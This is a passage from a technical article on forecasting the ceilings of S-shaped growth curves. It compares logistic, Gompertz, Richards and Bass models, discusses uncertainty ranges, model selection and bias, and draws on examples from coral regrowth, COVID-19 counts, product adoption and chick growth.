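The readings and the curve are the same in all four cases. More precise readings reduce the problem but do not always remove it. With s at 1, the profile range ends at 111, but a uniform prior up to one million would still put more than 90% of the probability on ceilings above 1,000. Each of those ceilings fits badly, but there are so many that together they have more probability than the ceilings that fit well.

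In *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012) found this effect in a ten-parameter model of how a hormone binds to cells. For one parameter, the best fit was about −1.8 on a base-10 log scale, but the likelihood levelled off at higher values. Most of the posterior probability lay above zero on that scale, at values more than 60 times the best fit. After they added more data, the posterior settled close to the original best fit.

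The tumour measurements used by Porthiyas and colleagues show the same sensitivity for a growth curve's ceiling. The experimenters had to put the mice down once their tumours reached 1,500 cubic millimetres, so they could not observe the final approach to the ceiling. The priors allowed ceilings of up to a million cubic millimetres. A uniform prior makes a ceiling between 10,000 and 20,000 ten times as probable as one between 1,000 and 2,000, while a log-uniform prior makes them equally probable. The data constrained the lower end of the range fairly well, but the choice of prior strongly affected the upper end. Porthiyas and colleagues prefer the log-uniform prior, which is sensible when even the order of magnitude is unknown, though the table shows that the maximum chosen for that prior also matters.

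A strength of the Bayesian approach is that the prior can include real knowledge of the ceiling. Without such knowledge, the forecaster should repeat the fit with a different prior and a higher maximum. If the upper end of the range moves a lot, it depends more on the prior than on the readings.

### Early, middle and late readings

Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, tested how the timing of readings affects these ranges. They simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 79.74%, based on the regrowth of a coral reef, and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Each test used 30 readings, split equally between two or all three of the dates when the curve was at about 10%, 83% and 99.5% of its ceiling. They treated the starting level and the size of the noise as known, and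 drew the 95% confidence region for the growth rate and ceiling.

With only early and middle readings, the region was extremely wide but finite. Including late readings, with the total still at 30, shrank it considerably. The table also gives an approximate standard error for the ceiling from the same set-up.

| Dates of the 30 readings | Standard error of the ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| Early and middle | 3.8 points |
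| Early, middle and late | 0.8 points |
| Middle and late | 0.6 points |

The best times to take readings depend on which parameters are being estimated. When Sharp and colleagues treated the ceiling as known and estimated the growth rate and starting level instead, early and middle readings gave the tightest region for the two parameters. Middle and late readings could not confine them to a closed region.

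These tests are easier than most real forecasting problems, because the curve has already reached 83% of its ceiling by the "middle" date and only two parameters are unknown. If the starting level were also unknown, readings at two dates could not determine the ceiling, since logistic curves with many different ceilings pass through any two points.

The study also tried drawing the regions with a geometric method that treats each combination of parameters as a point on a curved surface. The distance between two points reflects how easily data could be used to distinguish them. Shortest paths of a fixed length, drawn outwards from the best fit, mark an approximate 95% region. For early and middle readings, these paths matched the likelihood region well in the directions where the fit worsened quickly. In the direction where it hardly worsened, they did not reach the true values.

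Both kinds of region rely on approximations that improve with more data. In a simpler test, Sharp and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from ten observations. The 95% likelihood regions contained the true values 93.2% of the time, and the 95% geometric regions 88.0%. With 1,000 observations, both rates were within 0.2 percentage points of 95%.

### Every range assumes a curve and a noise model

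Like Modis and Debecker's look-up tables, all four methods assume the formula for the curve is correct, so "95%" means 95% *if the series follows this curve*. The next table shows how much this assumption matters for the readings 50, 70 and 80, again with s at 1.

| Curve | Best estimate of L | 95% profile range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential with offset | 90.0 | 82 to 111 |
| Gompertz | 87.3 | 81 to 100 |
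| Logistic | 85.6 | 81 to 95 |

A true ceiling of 105 would be well inside the first range and outside the other two. The choice of curve can also determine whether a range has both a lower and an upper limit. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models*, a study of regrowing coral, found that its data were enough to identify the parameters of the logistic curve but not those of the Gompertz or Richards.

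The size and pattern of the noise can also affect the range. If the errors are twice as large as the forecaster assumed, the 95% range from 82 to 111 contains the true ceiling only about 67% of the time, even if the curve is right. If errors are a constant percentage of the level, the logistic and Gompertz ranges have no upper limit once the typical error exceeds 4.2%. This threshold equals 2.1 points for the first reading and 3.4 for the last. When the noise has a constant size, the threshold is 2.8 points for all three readings.

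## Choosing between the four curves

Goodness of fit rarely settles which curve to choose, because the curves can nearly coincide over the observed data and diverge only afterwards. The table gives more detail on an earlier example, in which a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100 and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 66 meet at the start, middle and end of the observed period.

| Time, in observed periods | Gompertz | Logistic |
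| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| 0.5 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 0.75 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| 1 (last reading) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1.5 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 64.6 |

The two curves stay within about 0.7 points of each other up to the last reading, a gap smaller than the standard error of a Pew survey. Wolfram's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models*, an interactive demonstration, concludes that most three-parameter S-curves are interchangeable because they fit about equally well. That conclusion is reasonable for a smooth summary of finished growth, but not for forecasting.

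R² is particularly unhelpful for choosing between these curves, because any curve that rises when the data rise will account for nearly all of the variation. *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak* (Molina-Cuevas, 2020) cites a large simulation study in which adjusted R² rarely differed between S-curves before the third or fourth decimal place.

### What the usual tests can detect

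*Akaike's information criterion* (AIC) compares curves by their fit, with a penalty for each parameter. For independent normal errors of constant size it is

AIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + 2p

where n is the number of readings, SSE the sum of squared residuals and p the number of parameters, including the size of the noise. Lower is better. For short series, forecasters usually add a correction of 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), which gives the AICc. If one curve's AICc is higher than another's by Δ, the *evidence ratio* between them is exp(Δ/2), so a difference of 6 means odds of about 20 to 1. Rescaling the values of exp(−Δ/2) so that they add up to 1 gives the *Akaike weights*.

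For the ten spruce heights fitted earlier, the rounded residual errors give the logistic an AICc about 6.5 higher than the Gompertz, an evidence ratio of roughly 25 in favour of the Gompertz. But the exponential with offset and the Gompertz have about the same AICc, so the criterion can't decide between their ceilings, which are almost nine metres apart. With so few readings, AICc is also very unlikely to select the Richards curve, because the fourth parameter adds 9 to the score and the better fit lowers it by less than 1.

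AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict new readings from the same stretch of the series. It doesn't measure how well the curve will predict a later stretch, which forecasters need to know.

Residuals can show that a curve has the wrong shape. If the logistic in the table were fitted to readings from the Gompertz, the residuals would tend to be positive in the first half and negative in the second. Noise easily hides this pattern. With a standard error of 0.9 points, the forecaster would need more than 25 readings to expect an evidence ratio of 20 in favour of the true curve.

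A *hold-out test* comes closer to the real task. The forecaster fits each curve to the early part of the series and scores its forecasts against the later part. In the example, readings for another half-period would reveal a gap of seven points. But the test can only check forecasts up to the last reading, and it leaves the latest data, which are the most informative about the ceiling, out of the fit. One unusual year at the cut-off can also decide the result. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, describes the standard remedy of moving the cut-off forward one period at a time and averaging the errors, though many series are too short for this. MacRae cites a collection of 926 series on the spread of household appliances, electronics and telecoms equipment, each with at least seven observations. Of these series, 39% had exactly seven and only 8% had 20 or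 more.

### Regrowing coral

Another approach is to ask which curve's parameters can be estimated precisely from the data. Simpson and colleagues did this in *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* (2022), using measurements of hard coral near Lady Musgrave Island, on the Great Barrier Reef. A disturbance had reduced the coral to a few per cent of the area, and it took more than a decade to grow back to about 80%. They fitted the logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves and computed a profile likelihood for each parameter.

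The data constrained the parameters of the logistic but not those of the other two curves. In the estimates that Sharp and colleagues reused, the logistic had a ceiling of 79.7%, a starting cover of 0.7% and a rate constant of 0.91 a year. For the Gompertz, the estimated time scale of regrowth, 1/k, was 625 days if the starting cover was estimated along with the other parameters, and 1,429 days if uncertainty in the starting cover was ignored. The climb from the inflection point to 90% of the ceiling would take 3.9 years with the first estimate and 8.8 years with the second.

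The formulas suggest why the starting cover causes such trouble. A logistic curve with the reef's growth rate takes five years to rise from 0.001% to 0.1% of its ceiling, so later readings help to estimate where it began. A Gompertz curve with a time scale of 625 days makes the same rise in under 11 months, so very different starting levels lead to much the same curve once the coral is visible.

Simpson and Maclaren (2024), in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*, returned to the same reef with the Richards curve alone.

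| Parameter | Best estimate | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | 81.7% | 78.5% to 85.6% |
| Shape parameter, ν | 0.34 | 0.13 to 1.28 |
| Starting cover | 0.09% | 0.0001% to 1.03% |
| Early growth rate, k/ν | 2.0 a year | 0.8 to 7.3 a year |

They regard the first three parameters as identified, but not the early growth rate, because its profile was flat. The range for ν includes the logistic's value of 1 and excludes the Gompertz's value of 0. This is only weak evidence against the Gompertz, because the search had limits on each parameter and the 0.0001% looks like one of them. *A Symmetry-based Framework for Model Selection of Coral Reef Population Growth Models* (2023) also found evidence against the Gompertz in real reef data, using a test of how quickly each model's fit deteriorates when the data are transformed. *Parameter Estimation for Differential Equation Models Using Generalized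 Profiling* (2026) refitted the logistic to the Lady Musgrave data and got estimates close to the earlier ones, which supports the fitting but doesn't test the choice of curve.

The case for the logistic is strongest when the aim is to compare how fast different reefs recover, because that comparison needs a rate the data can constrain. The case that the logistic is true is weaker, because a curve with fewer or less flexible parameters is usually easier to identify whether or not the series follows it. The choice of curve hardly affects the ceiling on this reef, since the coral had already reached it. If a series is unfinished, however, choosing the curve with the tidiest profiles could mean choosing the one that most understates the uncertainty.

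The Gompertz model is not always hard to identify, either. *In silico modeling of directed differentiation of induced pluripotent stem cells*, a study of cell cultures, selected a Gompertz version and then found finite ranges for all its parameters. A related study, *In silico modeling of anterior foregut endoderm differentiation towards lung epithelial progenitors*, shortlisted logistic and Gompertz versions, but each had a parameter that the data could not restrict to a finite range, and the study used an exponential version instead.

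### Identifiable in principle and identifiable with noise

Liyanage and colleagues, whose result for error-free case counts came up earlier, also ran a separate test on noisy data. They examined six epidemic models, including the Gompertz, the Richards and a "generalised Richards" that also allows early growth to be slower than exponential.

For perfect data, they reduced each model to an equation containing only new cases and their rates of change. The Gompertz version is short. If g is the percentage growth rate of new cases, then

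g′ = −k·(g + k)

Exact values of g and g′ at a single moment are therefore enough to find k. The total so far is new cases divided by (g + k), and the ceiling is that total multiplied by exp((g + k)/k). In theory, an epidemic's final size can thus be calculated from data at a single early moment. All six models passed this test, although the most detailed one, which tracks infected and recovered people separately, also needed the population size as an input.

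The same equation shows why this is little comfort in practice. Suppose there are 100 new cases a week, growing at 20% a week.

| Weekly change in g | k, per week | Final size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 points | 0.073 | 15,300 |
| −3 points | 0.100 | 6,700 |
| −4 points | 0.124 | 4,200 |

The forecast depends on how fast a growth rate is changing, and ordinary noise in weekly counts would swamp a difference of one point.

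Liyanage and colleagues took curves fitted to monkeypox, Ebola and COVID-19 data, generated 1,000 noisy data sets at each of four noise levels from 1% to 20%, and refitted the curve to each set. They report that the parameters of every model they tested were practically identifiable, but their standard was lenient. A parameter passed if its average error was no more than ten times the noise level, which allows an average error of 200% at 20% noise.

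Some of the published ranges are also too narrow to be right. For the Richards curve and monkeypox, the range for the final size at 20% noise is 28,998 to 29,002 cases. With 32 weekly counts that are each off by 20%, the range should be about 4,000 cases wide even if the timing and shape of the curve were known exactly. Errors of 0.2 *cases* a week would produce roughly the published widths. In the Gompertz test, where the average errors were around 1%, the noise seems to have been on the intended scale.

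Even with the right noise, the test would be easy, because each artificial data set covers a whole epidemic and comes from the curve being fitted to it. The results therefore don't show how accurate forecasts are early in an epidemic or when the wrong curve is chosen.

The study's AIC rankings also need to be read with care. For COVID-19, the generalised Richards model has the lowest AIC, 1,646 against 1,753 for the Gompertz, yet its mean squared error is more than twice as large. The reported figures make sense only if the generalised Richards was fitted to 90 counts and the others to 100. AIC values are comparable only between models fitted to the same data, and with the same average error over 100 counts the generalised Richards would have scored about 1,841. For monkeypox, it has nearly three times the squared error of the ordinary Richards. The ordinary Richards is a special case of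 the generalised model, so the generalised model's best fit must be at least as good, and the search for its parameters must have stopped before reaching that fit. Both problems can be caught by checking, before comparing AIC values, that all the curves were fitted to the same data and that none fits worse than a simpler curve it contains.

### One outbreak, several endings

Molina-Cuevas fitted four curves to cumulative COVID-19 cases in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom up to 28 April 2020. The plain logistic performed so badly that Molina-Cuevas replaced it with a version that has a free lower level, and also used a similar four-parameter Gompertz. The table gives the results for the European Union, where "Length" is the number of days until the curve is within one case of its ceiling.

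| Curve | Inflection point | Final size | Length | Akaike weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richards | day 68.9 | 1,094,000 | 247 days | 0.935 |
| Gompertz, four parameters | day 68.5 | 1,121,000 | 262 days | 0.052 |
| Gompertz, three parameters | day 68.5 | 1,124,000 | 265 days | 0.013 |
| Logistic, four parameters | day 71.2 | 978,000 | 177 days | practically 0 |

All four curves had an adjusted R² above 0.998. Their estimates of the inflection point are within three days of each other, but their estimates of when the outbreak would end differ by almost three months. The 95% ranges for the final size do not help with the choice, since the logistic range, which ends at 994,000, does not overlap with the Richards range, which begins at 1,074,000.

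The weights may overstate the certainty of the choice, because they assume independent errors and these readings are running totals, whose errors are correlated. If the correlation left only a tenth as much information as the number of readings suggests, the differences in AICc would shrink about tenfold, and the odds for the Richards over the four-parameter Gompertz would fall from 18 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The odds against the logistic would still be more than 1,000 to 1. Its fitted lower level of −10,471 cases is another sign of a bad fit, since a case count can't be negative.

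For the United States, the three-parameter Gompertz ranked first, with a weight of only 0.48. The Richards and both Gompertz curves predicted a final total of about 1.35 million, and the logistic predicted 1.04 million. The country had passed all of these totals by the end of May 2020. Model selection rejected the worst curve, but even the best one predicted too low a total. Molina-Cuevas had warned that lifting lockdowns could start a new wave of growth, which none of the curves can represent.

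### Which curves have forecast best

Hold-out comparisons across many series are better evidence for choosing a forecasting model than fits to a single series. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam tested 17 models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and scored its forecasts for the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" logistic, which starts each forecast from the latest observation, did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic and the flexible logistic.

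Their next study, *Technological Forecasting* (1998), collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the inflection point. They then tried to identify the model behind each simulated series from the fit and stability of the candidates. Finding the right class was easier than finding the best model. This makes sense for the Richards family, where ν sets the height of the inflection point. Once a series has clearly passed its inflection point, a forecaster can tell whether that point came early or late, but not which of several formulas with the same timing produced the series.

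In a 2001 chapter, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam drew four principles from the research:

1. No single diffusion model is best for every process.
2. A forecast that uses a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is hard to beat.
3. Simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones.
4. Short-term forecasts are a good guide to whether a model is appropriate.

Other comparisons broadly agree. According to MacRae, Young's 1993 competition between growth curves found that models that fit early data well did not always forecast best, and that their ranking depended on the situation. *Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, a dissertation on growth models, also found only a weak relationship between fit and forecasting ability. It found that the Gompertz, the Normal and the Fisher-Pry model (a logistic with its ceiling at 100%)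 forecast significantly better than two alternatives at low levels of adoption, but that all the models did equally well at high levels.

MacRae's own comparison used 25 data series on declining technologies. The logistic and the Bass model, an S-curve that separates independent buyers from imitators, were consistently the best of four diffusion models, ahead of the Gompertz. But over short horizons, a straight line through the last three readings matched or beat them. This limits the fourth principle. Poor short-term forecasts are a good reason to drop a curve, but accurate ones show little about the ceiling, since a straight line can produce them without having a ceiling at all.

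### Fixing the shape or estimating it

Fixing ν at 1 assumes knowledge that the forecaster seldom has, which is a reason to consider the Richards curve even though the third principle seems to count against it. McGowan (1986), in *Note the use of growth curves in forecasting market development*, fitted a four-parameter generalised logistic to several data sets and judged it a worthwhile alternative to the logistic and Gompertz curves.

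For the readings of 50, 70 and 80, with a standard error of 1 and ν fixed at 1, the 95% range for the ceiling was 81 to 95. If ν can take any value from −1 to 1, the range widens to 81 to 111, because each of those curves passes exactly through the readings and the range has to include every ceiling that is acceptable under any of them. Allowing ν to go down to −4 would admit another curve that fits perfectly, with a ceiling of 141. The range of 81 to 95 would exclude a true ceiling of 105, but the wide range might be of little use to someone planning a factory.

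More readings help only if they come late enough. Even though the coral series continued until it reached its ceiling, its range for ν was still 0.13 to 1.28.

Simple curves can still give better point forecasts when they are wrong, because estimating ν from a short series may add more error than fixing it at a slightly incorrect value. This explains how the logistic can forecast held-out data best in markets that are not logistic. Its range is still invalid, because it leaves out the error from fixing ν. A forecaster can sensibly use a three-parameter curve for the central forecast and vary ν to find the range. Simpson and Maclaren do something similar with their reef. They compute curves for the parameter combinations that the data allow and report the band these curves cover, so they can make a prediction even though the growth rate is poorly identified.

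### Averaging over curves

A forecaster can fit several curves and average their forecasts, either equally or by Akaike weight, instead of choosing one curve. In Meade and Islam's simulations, the combined forecasts tended to outperform the individual ones. Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2019), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, describe substantial evidence from forecasting in general that combining reduces errors. MacRae cites gains of 7% and 12% for judgmental forecasts, and evidence that simple averages do at least as well as more sophisticated weights. Combining helps because the errors partly cancel. If a logistic levels off too early and an exponential with offset too late, their average will be closer to the truth than at least one of them, and often both.

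The range should reflect the disagreement between the curves as well as the uncertainty within each. If curve i has weight w_i, ceiling L_i and standard error s_i, and the weighted average ceiling is M, the combined variance is

Σ w_i·[s_i² + (L_i − M)²]

The exponential, Gompertz and logistic each have three parameters and fit the three readings perfectly, so they get equal weights. Their ceilings of 90.0, 87.3 and 85.6 average 87.6. Their standard errors are 5.7, 4.1 and 3.2, and the combined standard error is 4.8. The resulting 95% range, 78 to 97, is wider than the logistic's own standard-error range but still excludes 105, which the exponential's profile included. Averaging treats the long-tailed exponential as one possibility among three. A planner for whom a high ceiling would be harmful may prefer the full span of 81 to 111.

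An average of ceilings is also unusable if one of them is enormous or infinite, as often happens with early data. It is safer to average the forecasts for a particular date, or to take the median ceiling. Kourentzes and colleagues add that the forecaster has to consider which forecasts to include in the pool. In the COVID-19 comparison, including the logistic at equal weight would have lowered the forecast American total from about 1.35 million to 1.27 million, further from the actual total. Every curve in the pool was too low, so no weighted average of them could have been high enough.

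## Why estimated asymptotes are often too low, and what outside knowledge adds

The American COVID-19 forecasts all levelled off too early, and errors in that direction are common. The most careful studies of these errors come from marketing, where the Bass model is the usual curve for estimating how many people will eventually buy a product.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass published the model in 1969 to describe sales of consumer durables. It assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and that others imitate earlier buyers. If y is the number of buyers so far and L the eventual number, then

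y′ = (p + q·y/L)·(L − y)

Here p is the *coefficient of innovation* and q the *coefficient of imitation*. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.4 a year, the people who have not yet bought do so at a rate of 2% a year at launch, and 22% a year once half the market has bought. A technical note from DecisionPro, a marketing software company, gives the solution for a product launched at time zero:

y = L·(1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·exp(−(p + q)t))

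If q is zero, the Bass curve is the exponential with offset. As p approaches zero, the equation for y′ becomes the logistic. When p and q are both positive, the curve is the upper part of a logistic whose lower level is below zero, at −(p/q)·L. In the example, sales peak after 7.1 years, when 47.5% of the eventual buyers have bought. As the curve nears L, the remaining gap closes at rate p + q.

### Ceilings that rise as data arrive

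In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) tried to explain three odd patterns in published Bass fits. The estimated ceiling is often close to the number of buyers in the last period observed. The estimate of q tends to fall as later data are added, and to be lower when the estimated ceiling is higher.

An estimated ceiling that rises as data are added is stronger evidence of underestimation than one close to the last observation, which is correct if growth has finished. Van den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. If that pattern held until the market was full, a ceiling estimated when half the eventual buyers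 had bought would be about 30% too low.

Real markets could produce this drift without any fault in the estimates, for instance if the population is growing or prices are falling. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore simulated data from the Bass model, where the formula was correct and the true ceiling was fixed. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions typical of marketing data, nonlinear least squares could underestimate the ceiling and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of readings and how far the series still was from its ceiling. The estimate of q could fall from one year to the next only because the series was longer, and a marketing researcher might wrongly conclude that buyers were imitating each other less.

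The study attributes the bias to *ill-conditioning*, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of parameters. This is the long valley of nearly equal fits described earlier. Adding parameters to the model made the drift larger in six of the innovations.

Ill-conditioning explains the scatter in the estimates better than it explains why they are often too low. In the example of 50, 70 and 80, an upward error in the last reading raises the ceiling more than an equal downward error lowers it. Selection may add to the bias in published fits, since forecasters tend to discard a fit with an enormous ceiling and keep one with a ceiling just above the data. If each reading in the example has a standard error of 2.5, rejecting every ceiling above 120 lowers the median estimate from 90 to about 87.

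Some researchers have looked for a better estimator. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, argue that no unbiased estimator can remove the instability. They calculate how much information the timing of individual purchases contains about the eventual number of buyers, N, assuming that the Bass model is exactly right and that the forecaster already knows q and the initial rate of independent purchases. After m purchases, with m still small compared with N, the standard error of the best unbiased estimate is at least about

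√3·N² / m^1.5

The standard error is therefore larger than N until m is well above N^(2/3). For a product with a million eventual buyers, N^(2/3) is 10,000, and the standard error after that many buyers is still 1.7 million. It falls to 20% of N after about 42,000 buyers. If the product spreads mainly by word of mouth, sales grow exponentially at first, so reaching the first 10,000 buyers takes about two-thirds of the time needed to reach peak sales.

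This limit of 42,000 buyers is only 4% of the market, far below the half of the curve in the earlier rules, because it accounts only for the randomness in when each person buys. Real sales also respond to prices, advertising and the economy, and those disturbances do not average out just because a market is large.

### When the drift runs the other way

Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimated ceiling can also fall as data arrive. They used a more general curve, the gamma/shifted Gompertz:

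y = L·(1 − exp(−bt))·(1 + β·exp(−bt))^(−α)

The parameter α measures how alike potential buyers are, with higher values for more uniform populations. When α is 1, the model gives the Bass curve.

The next table shows how this affects a Bass fit even without noise. The true ceiling is 100 and β is 20. Each Bass curve starts from zero at launch and passes exactly through three equally spaced readings, the last at the level in the first column.

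| Last reading | Bass ceiling, varied buyers (α = 0.5) | Bass ceiling, uniform buyers (α = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 194 | 75 |
| 75 | 127 | 85 |
| 90 | 106 | 95 |

In the varied population, enthusiasts buy at once and sales stay almost flat for some time. A Bass curve fitted to those flat sales gives much too large a market, and the estimate falls when sales drop. In the uniform population, few people buy at launch and sales then climb steeply, so the Bass ceiling starts too low and rises. Well after launch, the general curve behaves like a Richards curve with ν = 1/α, so the low ceiling in the uniform population agrees with the earlier finding that a logistic underestimates the ceiling when ν is below 1.

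Bemmaor and Lee found both patterns in simulated data and in 12 real adoption series. They describe the varied case as more right-skewed than the Bass model and the uniform case as more left-skewed. These labels can be confusing because the Gompertz belongs with the uniform case, even though its long upper tail would usually count as right skew.

In simulations, the estimated ceiling rose as readings were added even when the fitted model was correct. This supports Van den Bulte and Lilien's claim about the effect of noise. Fitting a curve of the wrong shape can strengthen or reverse this upward drift, so estimates are often, but not always, too low.

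The general curve did not solve the forecasting problem either. In simulated data, its forecasts were more accurate than the Bass model's one, two and three steps ahead. On the real series, they were more accurate one step ahead, but their accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's over two and three steps, and the general curve's parameters drifted more. This fits Meade and Islam's principle that simpler models tend to forecast better.

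### Keeping the highest ceiling

Modis describes the low-ceiling bias as universal. He writes that with any program, the fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the constraints of the fit allow, and that noisy readings make this worse by loosening those constraints. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the readings and keep the fit with the highest ceiling, usually one that weights recent readings heavily. He adds that this must stay "within reason" and requires "wise judgment".

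The latest readings matter most for the ceiling, so if the noise model gives them too little weight, extra weight is justified whether it raises or lowers the ceiling. Choosing the highest estimate is harder to defend. Suppose three fits are each unbiased, with a standard error of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. Picking the highest raises the average estimate by 6%. That would correct a bias of −6%, but the forecaster doesn't know the size of the bias, and for Bemmaor and Lee's varied populations the correction would go in the wrong direction. Two forecasters who try different sets of weights will also get different ceilings from the same data.

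The remedy did not prevent Modis's best-known failure, a forecast of the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates from a logistic fitted to data for 1901 to 1987. *Statistical Framework* (2024), a study of the prizes' regional distribution, puts his forecast for the end of 2002 at about 235, when the actual number was 270. Golden and Zantek (2004), in *Inaccurate forecasts of the logistic growth model for nobel prizes*, criticised the forecast as too low. Modis puts the shortfall at the 18% mentioned earlier, despite his "careful compensation" for the bias. The figures above give 13%, so he may have used a different count or date.

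He says he was unlucky and that the error was still within the ±20% given by his look-up tables. But the ±20% applies to the ceiling, and a forecast for a date fairly soon after the last reading should be more accurate. The total also includes all the prizes awarded before the forecast, so the percentage error on the later prizes was considerably larger. The tables also don't allow for picking the highest of several fits.

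The choice of series was probably a bigger problem than luck. A running total of American laureates can level off only if Americans stop winning, and nothing outside the data suggested that they would. Modis later replaced the logistic with a model in which American and other laureates compete. According to *Statistical Framework*, fitting that model to prizes up to 2009 implied that each side would win about half of all future prizes. The American total would then have no ceiling.

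### Combining a fit with an outside estimate

The limit that Baek and colleagues derived applies to unbiased estimates made from the series alone. A forecaster can get below it by using outside information, but this may bias the estimate if the information is wrong.

A hard bound on the asymptote, such as the size of the population, is often too high to help much. A physical limit can be much tighter if the series is really heading for it. A market survey can estimate the ceiling, with its own error, by asking people who do not own a product whether they ever expect to buy one.

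An uncertain estimate should enter the fit as one more reading. If the survey puts the ceiling at L0 with a standard error of s0, the forecaster minimises

SSE/s² + (L − L0)²/s0²

with SSE and s defined as before. The next table returns to the readings of 50, 70 and 80 and the exponential with offset, and adds a survey that puts the ceiling at 100 with a standard error of 10.

| Standard error of each reading | 95% range, readings alone | 95% range, readings and survey |
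| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82 to 111 | 84 to 110 |
| 2.5 | 76 to no upper end | 82 to 118 |

The survey hardly matters when the readings are precise, but it almost entirely determines the upper limit when they are noisy, since the survey alone would give 80 to 120. The forecaster should report the survey's influence, because a reader could otherwise mistake the range for evidence from the growth curve.

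Data on flu-like illness in the United States show how much knowing the ceiling could improve a forecast. Baek and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to individual flu seasons and forecast the greatest number of people ill at one time. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts were wrong by more than 50%. When they fixed the effective population size at the value estimated from the whole season, a little over 10% had errors that large. Forecasters don't have that value in advance, so this improvement is the most that outside knowledge could provide.

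### Borrowing from similar series

If other products, countries or outbreaks have already levelled off, their ceilings are evidence about the current one. Suppose a product's ceiling averages 85% in similar countries, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while a fit to the new country's data gives 70% with a standard error of 10 points. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives the new country's fit a weight of 0.2 and a combined estimate of 82%. The fit's weight rises as the country's data become more informative.

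A *hierarchical model* makes this calculation for all the series at once and estimates the variation between them from the data. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick used one to fit Richards curves to case totals from 40 countries up to 14 May 2020. They gave each country its own ceiling, rate and timing, but assumed that these varied around common averages. In one version, the averages also depended on 45 national characteristics, such as testing and the age of the population.

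They held out the last 2 to 28 days of each series and forecast them. Both pooled versions had smaller squared errors than separate fits to each country, and the advantage tended to grow with forecast length. The 45 characteristics made little further difference, so most of the gain came from pooling. But the score averages squared errors in numbers of cases, so the largest outbreaks dominate it.

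Pooling did not give realistic ceilings. The estimate for the United States was 1,760,569 cases, only 24% above the count on 14 May, and the country passed it within three weeks. The estimate for Brazil was 503,271. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* reports a later Richards fit that gave 2,276,152 cases for the state of São Paulo alone, and uses it to show that a curve can follow the data closely and still produce an unrealistic total. Pooling reduces errors specific to one series but can't correct an error that all the series share, and none of the 40 curves allowed for a second wave.

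For their county-level COVID-19 forecasts, Baek and colleagues estimated the effective population size only in regions where new infections had already peaked, then applied those estimates to similar regions that had not yet peaked. This was much more accurate than fitting each region separately when the target date was far off, and about as accurate when it was close. They tested the method on regions that had peaked by 21 May 2020, which is a favourable sample. Regions that peak early may also have smaller outbreaks than the rest, in which case the transferred estimates would be too low.

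Marketing researchers have similarly pooled data on past products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, combined 213 published fits from 15 articles and used the results as a starting point for estimating a new product's parameters. But averaging does not remove a bias that the published estimates share, so if imitation coefficients from unfinished series tend to be too high, their average will be too high as well.

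### Fixing the ceiling

The most direct way to use outside knowledge is to fix the asymptote, L, and estimate only the remaining parameters. Biologists who study young birds can often do this because they can weigh the adults. Ricklefs and Austin (2010), in *Potential Biases in Estimating the Rate Parameter of Sigmoid Growth Functions*, compared three ways of fitting logistic and Gompertz curves to the mass of growing chicks. One fixed the asymptote at adult mass. The other two estimated it from the data, one using all the readings and the other using only those up to 70% of adult mass.

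They first took two songbird species with different growth patterns and cut the series off at different ages, as if the chicks had left the nest earlier. Fixing the asymptote gave less biased growth rates and better fits than estimating it from the data. They then applied all three methods to 45 species of New World songbirds and checked how well the estimated rates were explained by adult mass, time in the nest and whether the species was tropical or temperate, all of which were already known to affect growth. Fixing the asymptote again worked best.

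A lower asymptote goes with a higher k, so if the floating asymptotes of species that leave the nest early come out too low, those species will seem to grow faster than they do. Fixing the asymptote removes this problem only if the fixed value is right. Ricklefs and Austin stress the need for accurate adult masses, and they found that the floating fits improved when they accounted for the ratio of a species' fitted asymptote to its adult mass.

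The next table shows the effect of a wrong ceiling. The true curve is a logistic with a ceiling of 100 and a k of 0.4 a year, observed from 10 to 70. Each fitted curve has the ceiling in the first column and passes through the first and last readings.

| Ceiling fixed at | Fitted k, per year | Level five years after the last reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.51 | 79 |
| 90 | 0.44 | 87 |
| 100 (true) | 0.40 | 95 |
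| 110 | 0.38 | 101 |
| 120 | 0.36 | 107 |

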